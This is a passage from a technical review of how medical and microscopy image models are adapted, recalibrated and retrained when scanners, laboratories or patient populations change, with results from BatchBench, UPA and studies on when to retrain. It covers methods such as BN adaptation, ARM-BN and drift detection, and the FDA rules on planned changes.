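Without replay, the updates improved the results on Canon images but left the model worse on GE images than a model that had never seen any. Replay with a varied memory prevented almost all of this loss but lowered the Canon result by 0.008.

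The random memory did less well because each new image replaced a randomly chosen old one. With 128 places, an image has a (127/128)⁷⁵⁸, or about 0.3%, chance of remaining after the stream's 758 Canon images arrive. The varied memory instead compares the visual style of the images and keeps a range of styles. A memory of 64 images was too small to prevent forgetting, and larger memories improved the results. Training on all the images at once was still better, so a developer who has kept the whole archive should consider doing so.

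Choosing images by their overall appearance can miss changes in the disease itself. This weakness appeared when Perkonigg and colleagues repeated the test on lung nodules. The nodules in the last dataset of that stream were smaller, averaging 6.0 mm across instead of 8.3 mm, and the model was slow to adapt. On that dataset, replay with the varied memory scored slightly below updating without replay, although it was clearly better on the three earlier ones.

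If the old images are no longer available, a developer can keep the old weights. Khan and colleagues left the original lane model unchanged and trained separate copies of its later layers for each new setting. A small classifier sends each image to the matching copy. Training on new settings therefore cannot make the original model worse, but an image sent to the wrong copy may get a poor result, and each new setting needs its own labelled images.

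## Images from a new laboratory or scanner

A laboratory or hospital that starts using an existing model often has no labelled images of its own. *BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) compared eight entries on microscope images from laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

### Two thousand compounds in new laboratories

The images come from JUMP-CP, a public collection from 13 laboratories. Each laboratory grows cells in plates with hundreds of small wells, adds a chemical compound to each treated well, and stains the cells with dyes that mark parts such as the DNA. It then photographs the wells through a microscope in five channels. In *BatchBench*, a model receives one image and must identify which of 2,000 compounds was added.

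Technical differences, which biologists call batch effects, also change the image. Microscopes and procedures differ between laboratories, and reagents and cell cultures change between experimental runs in the same laboratory. Even plates from the same run differ visibly.

Topf and colleagues divided the data by laboratory, with eight supplying training images, a ninth supplying images for choosing settings, and four supplying test images. Entrants may not train on data from the test laboratories, but their models may adapt to the unlabelled test images. Nobody retrained an entry on labels from the test laboratories, so the results don't show how much retraining would have helped.

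The class proportions change along with the appearance of the images:

| Compounds | Public images per compound | Share of public images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight positive controls | 6,072 | 51% | 36% |
| 293 from a reference library | 80 | 25% | 55% |
| All others | 12 | 24% | 9% |

The positive controls are compounds with strong, well-known effects, and laboratories put them on every plate. A model that guesses at random is right 0.05% of the time, but one that always names the same positive control is right about 4.5% of the time.

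### Hiding the laboratory from the network

All but one of the entries use a ResNet18, a small network with BN layers. Two of the entries, DANN and deepCORAL, are designed to stop the network from learning features that differ between laboratories.

DANN comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). It adds a second classifier, which tries to identify the laboratory from the same features that the main classifier uses to identify the compound. Each classifier learns to lower its own loss, but the layers that produce the features learn to minimise:

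L_compound − λ × L_laboratory

DANN trains its shared layers to produce features that improve the compound classifier's predictions and worsen the laboratory classifier's. It does this by multiplying the laboratory classifier's gradient by a negative number before passing it back to those layers.

Ganin and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + d + β + a term that shrinks as the samples grow

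Here d measures how well a classifier can tell source from target. In practice it is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is that classifier's error, so d is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time. The other term, β, is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on source and target. DANN lowers d, but it can raise β by removing information about the compounds.

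Suppose 80% of the images from laboratory A show compound 1, and 80% of those from laboratory B show compound 2. A feature that identifies the compound perfectly also identifies the laboratory 80% of the time, so d is 1.2. The network can reduce d to 0 only by making the compounds harder to tell apart. The laboratories in *BatchBench* do differ in their mix of compounds. For example, only seven of the nine public laboratories supplied images of the 293 library compounds.

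The other method, deepCORAL, requires less. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, match only the covariances of the features, which describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two laboratories and k features, the loss is:

L_compound + λ × ‖C_A − C_B‖² / (4k²)

C_A and C_B are the two covariance matrices, and the bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Suppose two features have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1 in laboratory A, while in laboratory B both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0. The squared differences are 9 and 0 for the variances, and 1 and 1 for the covariance, which appears twice in each matrix. Their sum is 11, and dividing by 16 gives 0.69.

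The compound loss is essential because a network trained on the second term alone could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same features. On pictures of office objects from three sources, Sun and Saenko raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%.

Both methods originally used unlabelled target images during training. Topf and colleagues instead compare the training laboratories with one another, so their versions are forms of robust training.

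### Training with one laboratory at a time

Two more entries adapt the ordinary ResNet18 to each test plate separately, one with BN adaptation and the other with TENT, which also trains the BN layers' scales and offsets to make predictions more certain. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) compares BN adaptation to the long-standing microscopy practice of averaging all the images from a run to estimate a technical distortion and then removing it.

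ARM-BN changes the training as well. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) noticed that BN adaptation computes its statistics from one group of images at a time, but ordinary training batches mix all the groups. ARM-BN therefore draws each training batch from a single group, such as one laboratory, and during use it again recomputes the statistics from one group at a time.

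For example, one channel might have a value of 3 for compound 1 and 5 for compound 2 in laboratory A. Laboratory B has a dimmer microscope, so its values are 1 and 3. In a mixed batch, a value of 3 could mean either compound. If each batch comes from one laboratory and contains both compounds equally, the BN layer subtracts a mean of 4 in laboratory A and 2 in laboratory B. Before any rescaling, compound 1 then always becomes −1 and compound 2 becomes +1. The later layers can learn this rule, and it still works in a third laboratory with a different brightness.

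Zhang and colleagues tested the method on handwriting, where one person's "2" can look like another's "a". On characters from new writers, average accuracy was 80.1% with ordinary training, 81.1% with BN adaptation and 85.7% with ARM-BN.

### Most of the gain comes from eight compounds

The table gives accuracy in the four new laboratories, averaged over three training runs. CS-ARM-BN is a version of ARM-BN that also uses images of untreated cells.

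| Entry | All images | Positive controls | Reference library | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ResNet18 | 17.5% | 46.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DANN | 17.0% | 46.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| deepCORAL | 20.1% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| BN adaptation | 24.4% | 64.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| TENT | 24.9% | 66.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| CS-ARM-BN | 25.6% | 66.0% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| ARM-BN | 26.0% | 66.5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

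BN adaptation raised overall accuracy by 6.9 points, and about 6.5 of those came from the eight positive controls. DeepCORAL did better on the less common compounds, identifying about 860 of the 25,352 library images, compared with 480 for BN adaptation. But BN adaptation identified about 2,400 more images of positive controls, so it ranks well above deepCORAL overall.

This is probably because new statistics can only restore features the network has already learned, and it may have learned few useful ones from 80 images per compound. DeepCORAL and ARM-BN, which change the training itself, had the highest accuracy on the library compounds. DANN also changes the training but did worse than the unadapted network on these compounds, which fits the concern that it removes information about them.

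The eighth entry was Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Topf and colleagues gave it coloured versions of the test images, along with the chemical formulas of all 2,000 compounds, but no example images. It named the correct compound for 41 of the 46,150 test images, which is close to chance.

*BatchBench* gives no accuracy for new images from the training laboratories, so readers cannot tell from the table alone how much of the low scores is due to the shift and how much to the difficulty of the task.

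### Untreated cells as a reference

Sanchez-Fernandez, Pinetz and colleagues make that comparison in *Closing the Domain Gap in Biomedical Imaging by In-Context Control Samples* (2026), on an easier task from the same collection with only the eight positive controls. They trained ResNet-50s on one laboratory's images, then tested them on new runs from that laboratory or on images from another. The top row gives the accuracy of a network trained and tested under the same conditions.

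| Method | New runs, same laboratory | Laboratory 3 → 8 | Laboratory 8 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 93.9% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Unadapted | 86.2% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| BN adaptation | 92.8% | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| ARM-BN | 93.5% | 87.4% | 79.5% |
| CS-ARM-BN | 93.0% | 88.4% | 77.6% |

Recomputing the BN statistics recovered nearly all the accuracy lost between runs, but only 55% to 66% of the accuracy lost between laboratories. These tests used large groups of images that included all eight compounds. In a real experiment, the compounds may all act on one protein, in which case BN adaptation removes part of the biological effect along with the technical one.

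Every plate also has negative controls, wells whose cells receive no active compound. The microscope and stain affect the images of these cells too, but the choice of compounds does not. CS-ARM-BN computes each BN layer's mean and variance from the treated and untreated images together, both in training and in use.

In the two-compound example, suppose a plate from laboratory B contains only compound 2, so all the treated images have a value of 3. BN adaptation subtracts their mean, and every value becomes 0, which no longer identifies the compound. Untreated cells from this laboratory have a value of 2. If the mean is taken over eight treated images and 24 untreated ones, it is 2.25, and compound 2 becomes +0.75, which is on the correct side of zero.

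Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on new runs from the same laboratory, using 36 treated images at a time and 288 controls. They made the mix of compounds more and more uneven, until nearly every treated image in a group showed the same compound.

| Method | Mild imbalance | Moderate | Strong | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| BN adaptation | 89.9% | 85.1% | 45.2% | 22.9% |
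| BN adaptation with controls | 87.9% | 87.1% | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| CS-ARM-BN | 92.7% | 92.4% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

Adding controls to an ordinary network prevented most of the damage, but under strong imbalance it still did worse than with no adaptation. Only the network trained with controls stayed ahead throughout. Controls also help when there are few treated images. With a single treated image, BN adaptation scored 13.0% and CS-ARM-BN 92.3%.

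To explain the benefit, Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues calculate the expected squared error in estimating a channel's technical offset from L treated images and C controls:

- Treated images only: m² + σ²/L
- Controls only: σ²/C
- Both: [L/(L + C)]² × m² + σ²/(L + C)

Here m is the average effect of the compounds on the channel, and σ² is the random variation between images. With 36 treated images and 288 controls, combining them divides the m² term by 81.

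By these formulas, however, controls alone would often be better still, because at those numbers adding the treated images reduces the error only if σ² is more than 32 times m². Yet when an ordinary network from laboratory 3 used only controls for its statistics in laboratory 8, its accuracy was 12.5%, the same as guessing among eight compounds. Training with controls-only statistics raised this to about 66%, roughly the accuracy of the unadapted network, while CS-ARM-BN reached 88% with moderate imbalance. The statistics a network uses after training evidently have to resemble those it was trained with, and the formulas don't account for this. They also cover only the mean, but untreated cells probably vary less than treated ones, which would affect the variance too.

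Controls can also correct models without BN layers. Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues used them to centre and rescale, for each plate, the output features of a transformer pre-trained on microscope images. This raised the transformer's accuracy from 38.9% to 68.8% in the move from laboratory 3 to laboratory 8, though the adapted ResNet-50s were still much more accurate. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to tissue slides, using control tissue from the current scan as the reference.

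Where no controls exist, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) recommends class-balanced statistics, similar to those in *pFedBBN*, for uneven batches of blood-cell images.

In *BatchBench*, CS-ARM-BN did slightly worse than ARM-BN. This may be because most test plates contained dozens of images of several compounds, so their statistics were already fairly reliable. A lack of control images from the new plates could also explain the result, as Topf and colleagues describe controls from the training laboratories but none from the test laboratories. If CS-ARM-BN had no controls from the new plates, the result is weak evidence about whether they help.

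The eight-compound task also gives some support for adapting per plate, as in *BatchBench*. BN adaptation reached 77.3% with one set of statistics for a whole laboratory, 79.0% with one per run and 79.8% with one per plate, but these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated experiments. Each plate had only about 288 images, but they shared the same technical conditions.

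### When the scores move but the ranking does not

A new scanner can cause a simpler problem in a two-class screening task by raising every score without changing the order of the scores. More cases then exceed the old threshold and are flagged. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases flagged) rises and specificity (the share of healthy cases left unflagged) falls, although the model separates diseased from healthy cases as well as before.

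The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. AUC can therefore stay stable even when the decision threshold no longer fits the new images.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct the scores without labels from the new scanner. Their method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), has three steps:

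1. Collect the model's scores on reference images, such as those that developers used to set the threshold, and on unlabelled images from the new scanner. For each set, work out what share of the scores lies below any given value.
2. Fit a series of straight lines that converts each score from the new scanner into the reference score with the same rank.
3. Convert every later score from that scanner in this way, and keep the old threshold.

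With F(s) as the share of scores at or below s, the conversion is:

s′ = F_reference⁻¹(F_new(s))

Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and 80% of the reference scores are below 0.40 and 90% are below 0.50. On the new scanner, 80% of the scores are below 0.60 and 90% are below 0.80. A new score of 0.80 therefore becomes 0.50. A score of 0.70 is halfway between 0.60 and 0.80, so it becomes 0.45, halfway between 0.40 and 0.50, and the model no longer flags the case.

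Moving the threshold to 0.80 would flag the same cases. UPA also improves the calibration of the scores, which matters if doctors use them to judge risk. In one comparison, the calibration error was 0.13 on the reference scanner and 0.29 on a new one, which UPA reduced to 0.14.

### Results on mammograms and tissue slides

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 12,285 breast-screening cases. Using 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner, they set the threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested the model on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. In each of 500 repetitions, they fitted UPA to 1,000 unlabelled cases and evaluated it on 2,500 others. They also tested a second model on Camelyon17 tissue slides from two new hospitals.

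The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect model scores 1, and random flagging scores 0.

| New source of images | Before UPA | After UPA |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto scanner, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens scanner, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE scanner, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Camelyon17, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Camelyon17, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

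On the IMS Giotto scanner, the index more than doubled. An index of 0.651 would mean about 83% for both sensitivity and specificity if the two were again equal. The index hardly changed elsewhere, because moving the threshold moderately can lower one measure by as much as it raises the other. But the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted substantially in all five cases, and UPA largely restored it. This is useful to a hospital that has planned its staffing and safety checks around a particular balance.

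Only about 250 new cases, with four mammograms each, were enough for UPA to correct the balance. At the cancer rates in these datasets, such a sample contains fewer than 20 images with cancer, so the conversion depends mostly on images without cancer.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a gradual replacement of one scanner by another, the addition of a second scanner, and a software update that sharpened the images. They refitted UPA separately for each scanner every week, using the previous two weeks of cases. On average, this kept sensitivity and specificity close together. A sudden update still leaves a short gap, because all the images used for fitting in the first week predate the update, as do half of those used in the second.

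### Changes in disease rates

UPA assumes that the share of diseased cases stays about the same. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each flags 26% of patients in a clinic where 10% have the disease. If the share with the disease rises to 40% and the scanner stays the same, the model should flag 44%. UPA would correct the higher scores as if they were a fault, bringing the flagged share back to 26%. Even if every flagged patient were ill, the model would miss 35% of the ill patients, up from 20%.

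This error also occurs in BN adaptation when class proportions change, but it matters less in screening. If the cancer rate doubled from 1.8% to 3.6%, the same model would flag 22.2% of women instead of 21.1%, so UPA would move the scores only slightly. If developers know the new disease rate, they can also resample the reference cases to match it.

It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the scanner or the patients have changed. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) makes the same point about lung scans, where the setting that controls image sharpness can change a nodule's measured size and therefore the recommended follow-up. The setting could be identified from the pixels but not from the information stored with the scan. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest monitoring the images and the patient population alongside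 UPA, and waiting a few days before correcting the scores so that staff can look for other causes.

### When recalibration is enough

UPA preserves the order of the scores from one scanner, so it cannot improve the AUC. It can replace the other repairs only if the model still ranks cases well, the disease rate is steady or known, and the decision depends on a threshold. The London mammography trial met the first condition, so a new threshold was a reasonable response. But Kelly and colleagues could confirm that the ranking was still good only because they knew which women had cancer, and just 73 of the 9,266 did. Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week, which made drift hard to detect.

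Recalibration was not enough for the Swiss mammography classifier. Blum and colleagues found that the best thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 16 for the Philips device, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. Replacing a common threshold of 23 with these reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of radiologist-detected cancers that the classifier flagged from 99 to 101. On Philips images, however, the classifier still missed eight cancers that radiologists had found. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same cases.

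Radiologists had found those eight cancers, so the images probably showed signs of disease. The classifier scored them lower than many healthy cases, and changing the threshold cannot correct that. Retraining on labelled Philips images might help, but Blum and colleagues consider it a reasonable option to withdraw the classifier from such a device until someone has tested a better model.

Moving to a new hospital can also make a model worse at ranking images, which lowers its AUC. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), the AUC of tissue classifiers fell by an average of 7% at a hospital outside the training data. Retraining with images altered to imitate differences in staining and tissue preparation recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues, however, found that AUC stayed stable on their tissue slides, so the type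 of image does not determine whether recalibration will be enough.

No single threshold separates the 2,000 compounds in *BatchBench*, so the network has to recover the differences between them. In tasks that do have a threshold, recalibration is still useful after other repairs. BN adaptation or retraining may improve the ranking but also shift the scores. UPA can then realign the scores with the old threshold without new labels, provided the disease rate has not changed.

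## Deciding when to retrain as images drift

Scanners, stains and patients keep changing after a hospital has repaired a model, so someone has to keep deciding whether to retrain it. Each retraining takes labels, computing time and staff time, and the new version may make errors that the old one didn't. Without retraining, though, a model that no longer fits its images keeps making extra mistakes.

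### Weighing the two costs

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives a simple rule for this choice. Katz's examples are business forecasts, but the reasoning applies to any model. Write p for the probability that a harmful shift has occurred, C for the full cost of retraining, and B for the cost of leaving a shifted model alone until someone intervenes. Keeping the model costs B if there has been a shift and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is p × B. Retraining costs C either way. It is therefore cheaper to retrain when:

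p > C / B

In Katz's example, C is about $1,000, which covers four hours of an engineer's time and an allowance for the risk of a bad update. A shifted model loses $500 a day. If the next scheduled update is 20 days away, B is $10,000, and the owner should retrain now when p is above 10%.

This rule treats the new model as ready at once. An image model usually needs new labels and validation first, and the old model stays in service in the meantime. Let c be the daily loss, H the number of days until the next scheduled update, and d the delay. Retraining now costs C + p × c × d on average, and keeping the model costs p × c × H, so the condition becomes:

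p > C / [c × (H − d)]

With a delay of 10 days, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. At 18 days it reaches 100%, so the owner may as well wait for the scheduled update. If retraining would remove only half of the extra mistakes, the thresholds double.

Katz recommends halving and doubling the estimated costs to see whether the decision changes. With the 10-day delay, varying C this way gives thresholds from 10% to 40%. An owner who puts the probability of a shift at 60% should retrain in every case. At 30% the answer depends on C, so C is worth estimating more carefully.

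### Forecasting whether a new model will pay for itself

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a series of decisions. In each period the owner either retrains or keeps the current model, and the aim is to minimise:

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. If a new model would lower the error rate by 4 percentage points for five periods, it would save 0.2 of the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong. That justifies retraining at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.9.

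Their method, UPF, makes the decision in four steps:

1. Record how well each past model did on the data from later periods.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts a model's error from when it was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and a measure of how far the data have shifted.
3. Use the regression to forecast a range of total costs with and without retraining now.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining. Using a high percentile guards against noisy forecasts.

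Regol and colleagues compared UPF with three drift alarms, which retrain the model whenever a statistical test detects a change. They also tested CARA, an earlier cost-based method that uses past data to choose either a performance threshold or a fixed interval for retraining. Only one of their seven datasets, the wildlife-camera set iWildCam, contains images. The table gives the total cost (lower is better) over a range of values of α. ADWIN, the drift alarm shown, was the best of the three on these datasets.

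| Method | iWildCam | Electricity prices | Flight delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 3.74 | 2.81 | 2.64 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 3.75 | 2.90 | 2.41 |
| CARA, performance threshold | 3.95 | 2.72 | 2.28 |
| UPF | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.29 |
| Perfect foresight | 2.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |

UPF had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays. On iWildCam, it closed 55% of the gap between ADWIN and perfect foresight, but over only three trials, compared with ten for the other datasets. Each new iWildCam model could also use a different pre-trained network, chosen by random search from 188 options. Retraining could therefore mean switching to a better or worse network, a bigger change than updating the same one.

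In the electricity results, the best schedule depended on the cost of retraining. When that cost was low (α = 0.1), ADWIN's total cost was 2.47 and that of CARA's performance threshold was 2.73. When it was high (α = 0.9), ADWIN's total cost was 3.27 and the CARA threshold's was 2.78. ADWIN doesn't take retraining cost into account, so it retrained once on average in both cases. UPF retrained 2.5 times at the low cost and 0.1 times at the high cost. With perfect foresight, the best numbers were 5.6 and 0, so UPF still retrained too rarely at the low cost.

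### Limited budgets and slow updates

In these experiments, a new model takes effect immediately. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) adds a delay and limits the number of retrainings to 5, 10 or 20. Its 3,933 runs compare retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining when recent errors exceed a threshold, retraining when ADWIN detects drift, and not retraining. The data are artificial data, network traffic and loan records, not images. The model is a simple linear classifier that receives the correct label straight after each prediction.

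The table gives accuracy on the artificial data after the labelling rule began to change, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Schedule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly performed best when the change was sudden or gradual. The error threshold performed best when the rule kept switching back and forth, but its lead over the fixed schedule was not statistically significant. The fixed schedule also had the highest average accuracy on the network and loan data.

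With a short delay, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before a sudden change and none after it, because false alarms had used up the retraining budget. ADWIN triggers retraining when later errors differ sharply from earlier ones, so it often missed gradual change and used only 30% of its budget.

The error threshold failed partly because it was poorly tuned. Dasari set the limit at 27% errors over the last 200 predictions, when the normal rate was 23.8%. The rate in a window of 200 varies by about 3 points by chance, so it would exceed the limit about one time in seven even if the images had not changed. A longer window or a higher limit would have saved more of the budget. But Dasari chose this setting because it looked suitable in trial runs, and a developer could easily make the same mistake.

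Delay can also reduce the number of updates, since a new retraining cannot start until the last one has finished. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but took 520, so the system skipped every second one and ran only about 10 of the 20 retrainings allowed. A hospital that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to label, train and validate would likewise get a new model only every two months.

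This arithmetic applies to image models too, but another of Dasari's findings is less likely to carry over. When the linear model also learned from every labelled example as it arrived, the choice of retraining schedule made almost no practical difference, and never retraining worked just as well. That result depends on immediate labels, which a mammography service doesn't have, and constant fine-tuning can make a deep network lose accuracy on its original images.

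### Why a detected shift may be harmless

The rule depends on the probability of a harmful shift, but many alarms detect any change in the data, harmful or not. In the earlier two-class example, an alarm could easily have detected the change in class proportions, but the untouched model's error stayed the same.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested a drift detector on 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after COVID-19 emerged. The detector compares the images, in compressed form, and the outputs of a classifier for 14 conditions with those from an earlier period. It detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed roughly stable.

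A model can be unsafe even when its average score is stable. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions moved more. They also warn that a classifier may label a new disease as normal if it hasn't been trained to recognise that disease.

The detector's sensitivity depended on which patient group grew and on how many images it had. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%. When the share of men increased, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% rise, but 500 images never gave a significant result. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Kore and colleagues therefore suggest labelling some images after an alarm and measuring performance again. This usually takes much less work than retraining, and it may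 show that retraining is unnecessary.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only harmful shifts. Their method, D3M, trains a model whose last layer produces a range of possible class scores for each image. It then works as follows:

1. On batches of ordinary held-out images, draw many sets of predictions from those ranges and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions.
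2. Repeat this to find the usual range of that highest rate.
3. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if the rate is above the 90th percentile of the usual range.

The reasoning is that plausible versions of the model disagree where the training data don't determine the answer and agree elsewhere. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. BBSD, which compares only the model's outputs, is one of the two parts of the detector in the X-ray study.

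| Images per check | Camelyon17, D3M | Camelyon17, BBSD | CIFAR-10.1, D3M | CIFAR-10.1, BBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 16% | 40% | 7% |
| 20 | 93% | 38% | 45% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 74% | 12% |

D3M needs far fewer images than BBSD on both datasets. But Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test whether D3M avoids raising alarms during harmless shifts, so there is less evidence that it does this for images. D3M would also miss a change in the labelling rule that left the images the same.

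An alarm can supply the probability in the retraining rule. Suppose the chance of a harmful shift before a check is 5%, and the detector performs as D3M did with 50 images from CIFAR-10.1. After an alarm, the probability is:

(0.05 × 0.74) / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 28%

That is above the 20% threshold in the example with a 10-day delay, so retraining would be worthwhile. If retraining cost twice as much, the threshold would be 40% and the same alarm would not justify retraining.

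### Renewed validation

In medicine, validation can cost more than training. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology tools* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Geneva University Hospitals, which scan more than 230,000 tissue slides a year. A first validation plan takes about 100 hours of work, and later plans for similar tools take about 10. Writing up the results takes up to 10 more. If an update needed 20 hours of this work at Katz's rate of $150 an hour, C would rise from $1,000 to $4,000, and the threshold with a 10-day delay would rise from 20% to 80%.

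The amount of testing depends on the change. Janowczyk and colleagues treat a new scanner model as a major change that calls for full revalidation, even if the algorithm stays the same. For a replacement scanner of the same model, a laboratory may only need to scan some slides on both machines and check that the results agree.

They also recommend looking for the cause of a fall in performance before changing the algorithm. A fixed algorithm doesn't drift by itself, so the cause is usually a change in staining, scanning or data handling. Correcting that process keeps the existing validation intact, while adjusting the algorithm, including by BN adaptation, may create a new version that needs validating again.

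Retraining may still be worth the work. The Geneva team built a tool that finds *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, but during testing pathologists' confidence in it was below the required level. The team retrained it on image patches that pathologists had flagged in routine use. Specificity rose from 88% to 94%, sensitivity stayed at 93%, and confidence passed the required level.

### Agreeing changes in advance

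Ultrasound models are likely to need frequent updates, because each new device can be a reason to consider retraining. Kumar and Blaivas (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* that a model's AUC often drops by several points when the model moves from one manufacturer's hospital machines to handheld devices or another brand.

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer can avoid this by getting a predetermined change control plan approved along with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

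- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing and testing them, including the criteria that a new version must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps this approach. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria still needs a new submission.

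A plan can shorten the delay, but it doesn't remove the cost of testing. In the running example, an extra week waiting for approval would raise the threshold from 20% to 67%. Hospitals still have to decide whether to accept each update, and Kumar and Blaivas advise them to record which version contributed to each examination. Japan has had its own scheme for updating medical AI since 2020.

Under these rules, robust training adds no later updates because it is complete before the first validation. Retraining fits a change plan well because the manufacturer can test each version against fixed criteria. BN adaptation is harder to fit because, although the FDA guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, statistics that change with every batch leave no fixed version to test. A hospital could instead estimate the statistics once for a new scanner, freeze them and validate the result.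 Freezing them reduced accuracy only slightly in Nado and colleagues' tests.

### BN adaptation while labels are gathered

BN adaptation could reduce mistakes until a retrained model is ready. The evidence for this is indirect, because adaptation and retraining were tested in separate experiments. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, the gain from BN adaptation in Jang and Chung's tests was roughly 40% of the gain Lee and colleagues got by fine-tuning all layers on labelled images.

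If losses fall in proportion, adaptation would cut the daily loss in the example from $500 to $300 and save $2,000 over a 10-day delay. It would also make retraining less urgent. If the hospital could keep using the adapted model until the scheduled update, the threshold for retraining early would rise from 20% to 33%.

Adaptation can do harm if the alarm is false. In Burns and Steinhardt's tests, it gained 11.3 points on CIFAR-10-C but lost 2.0 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With those figures, adaptation raises average accuracy only if:

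p × 11.3 > (1 − p) × 2.0

This is true when p is above 15%. An alarm that raises the probability to 28% would be enough, provided the shift resembles a corruption and the class proportions have stayed about the same.

The first labels collected for retraining can help show whether the adapted model is better than the original. A developer can run both models on the same 50 labelled images and count the cases where only one is right. Suppose only the adapted model is right in 12 cases and only the original in 3. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. The developer could then use the adapted model until the retrained one is ready, after checking that its decision threshold still fits.
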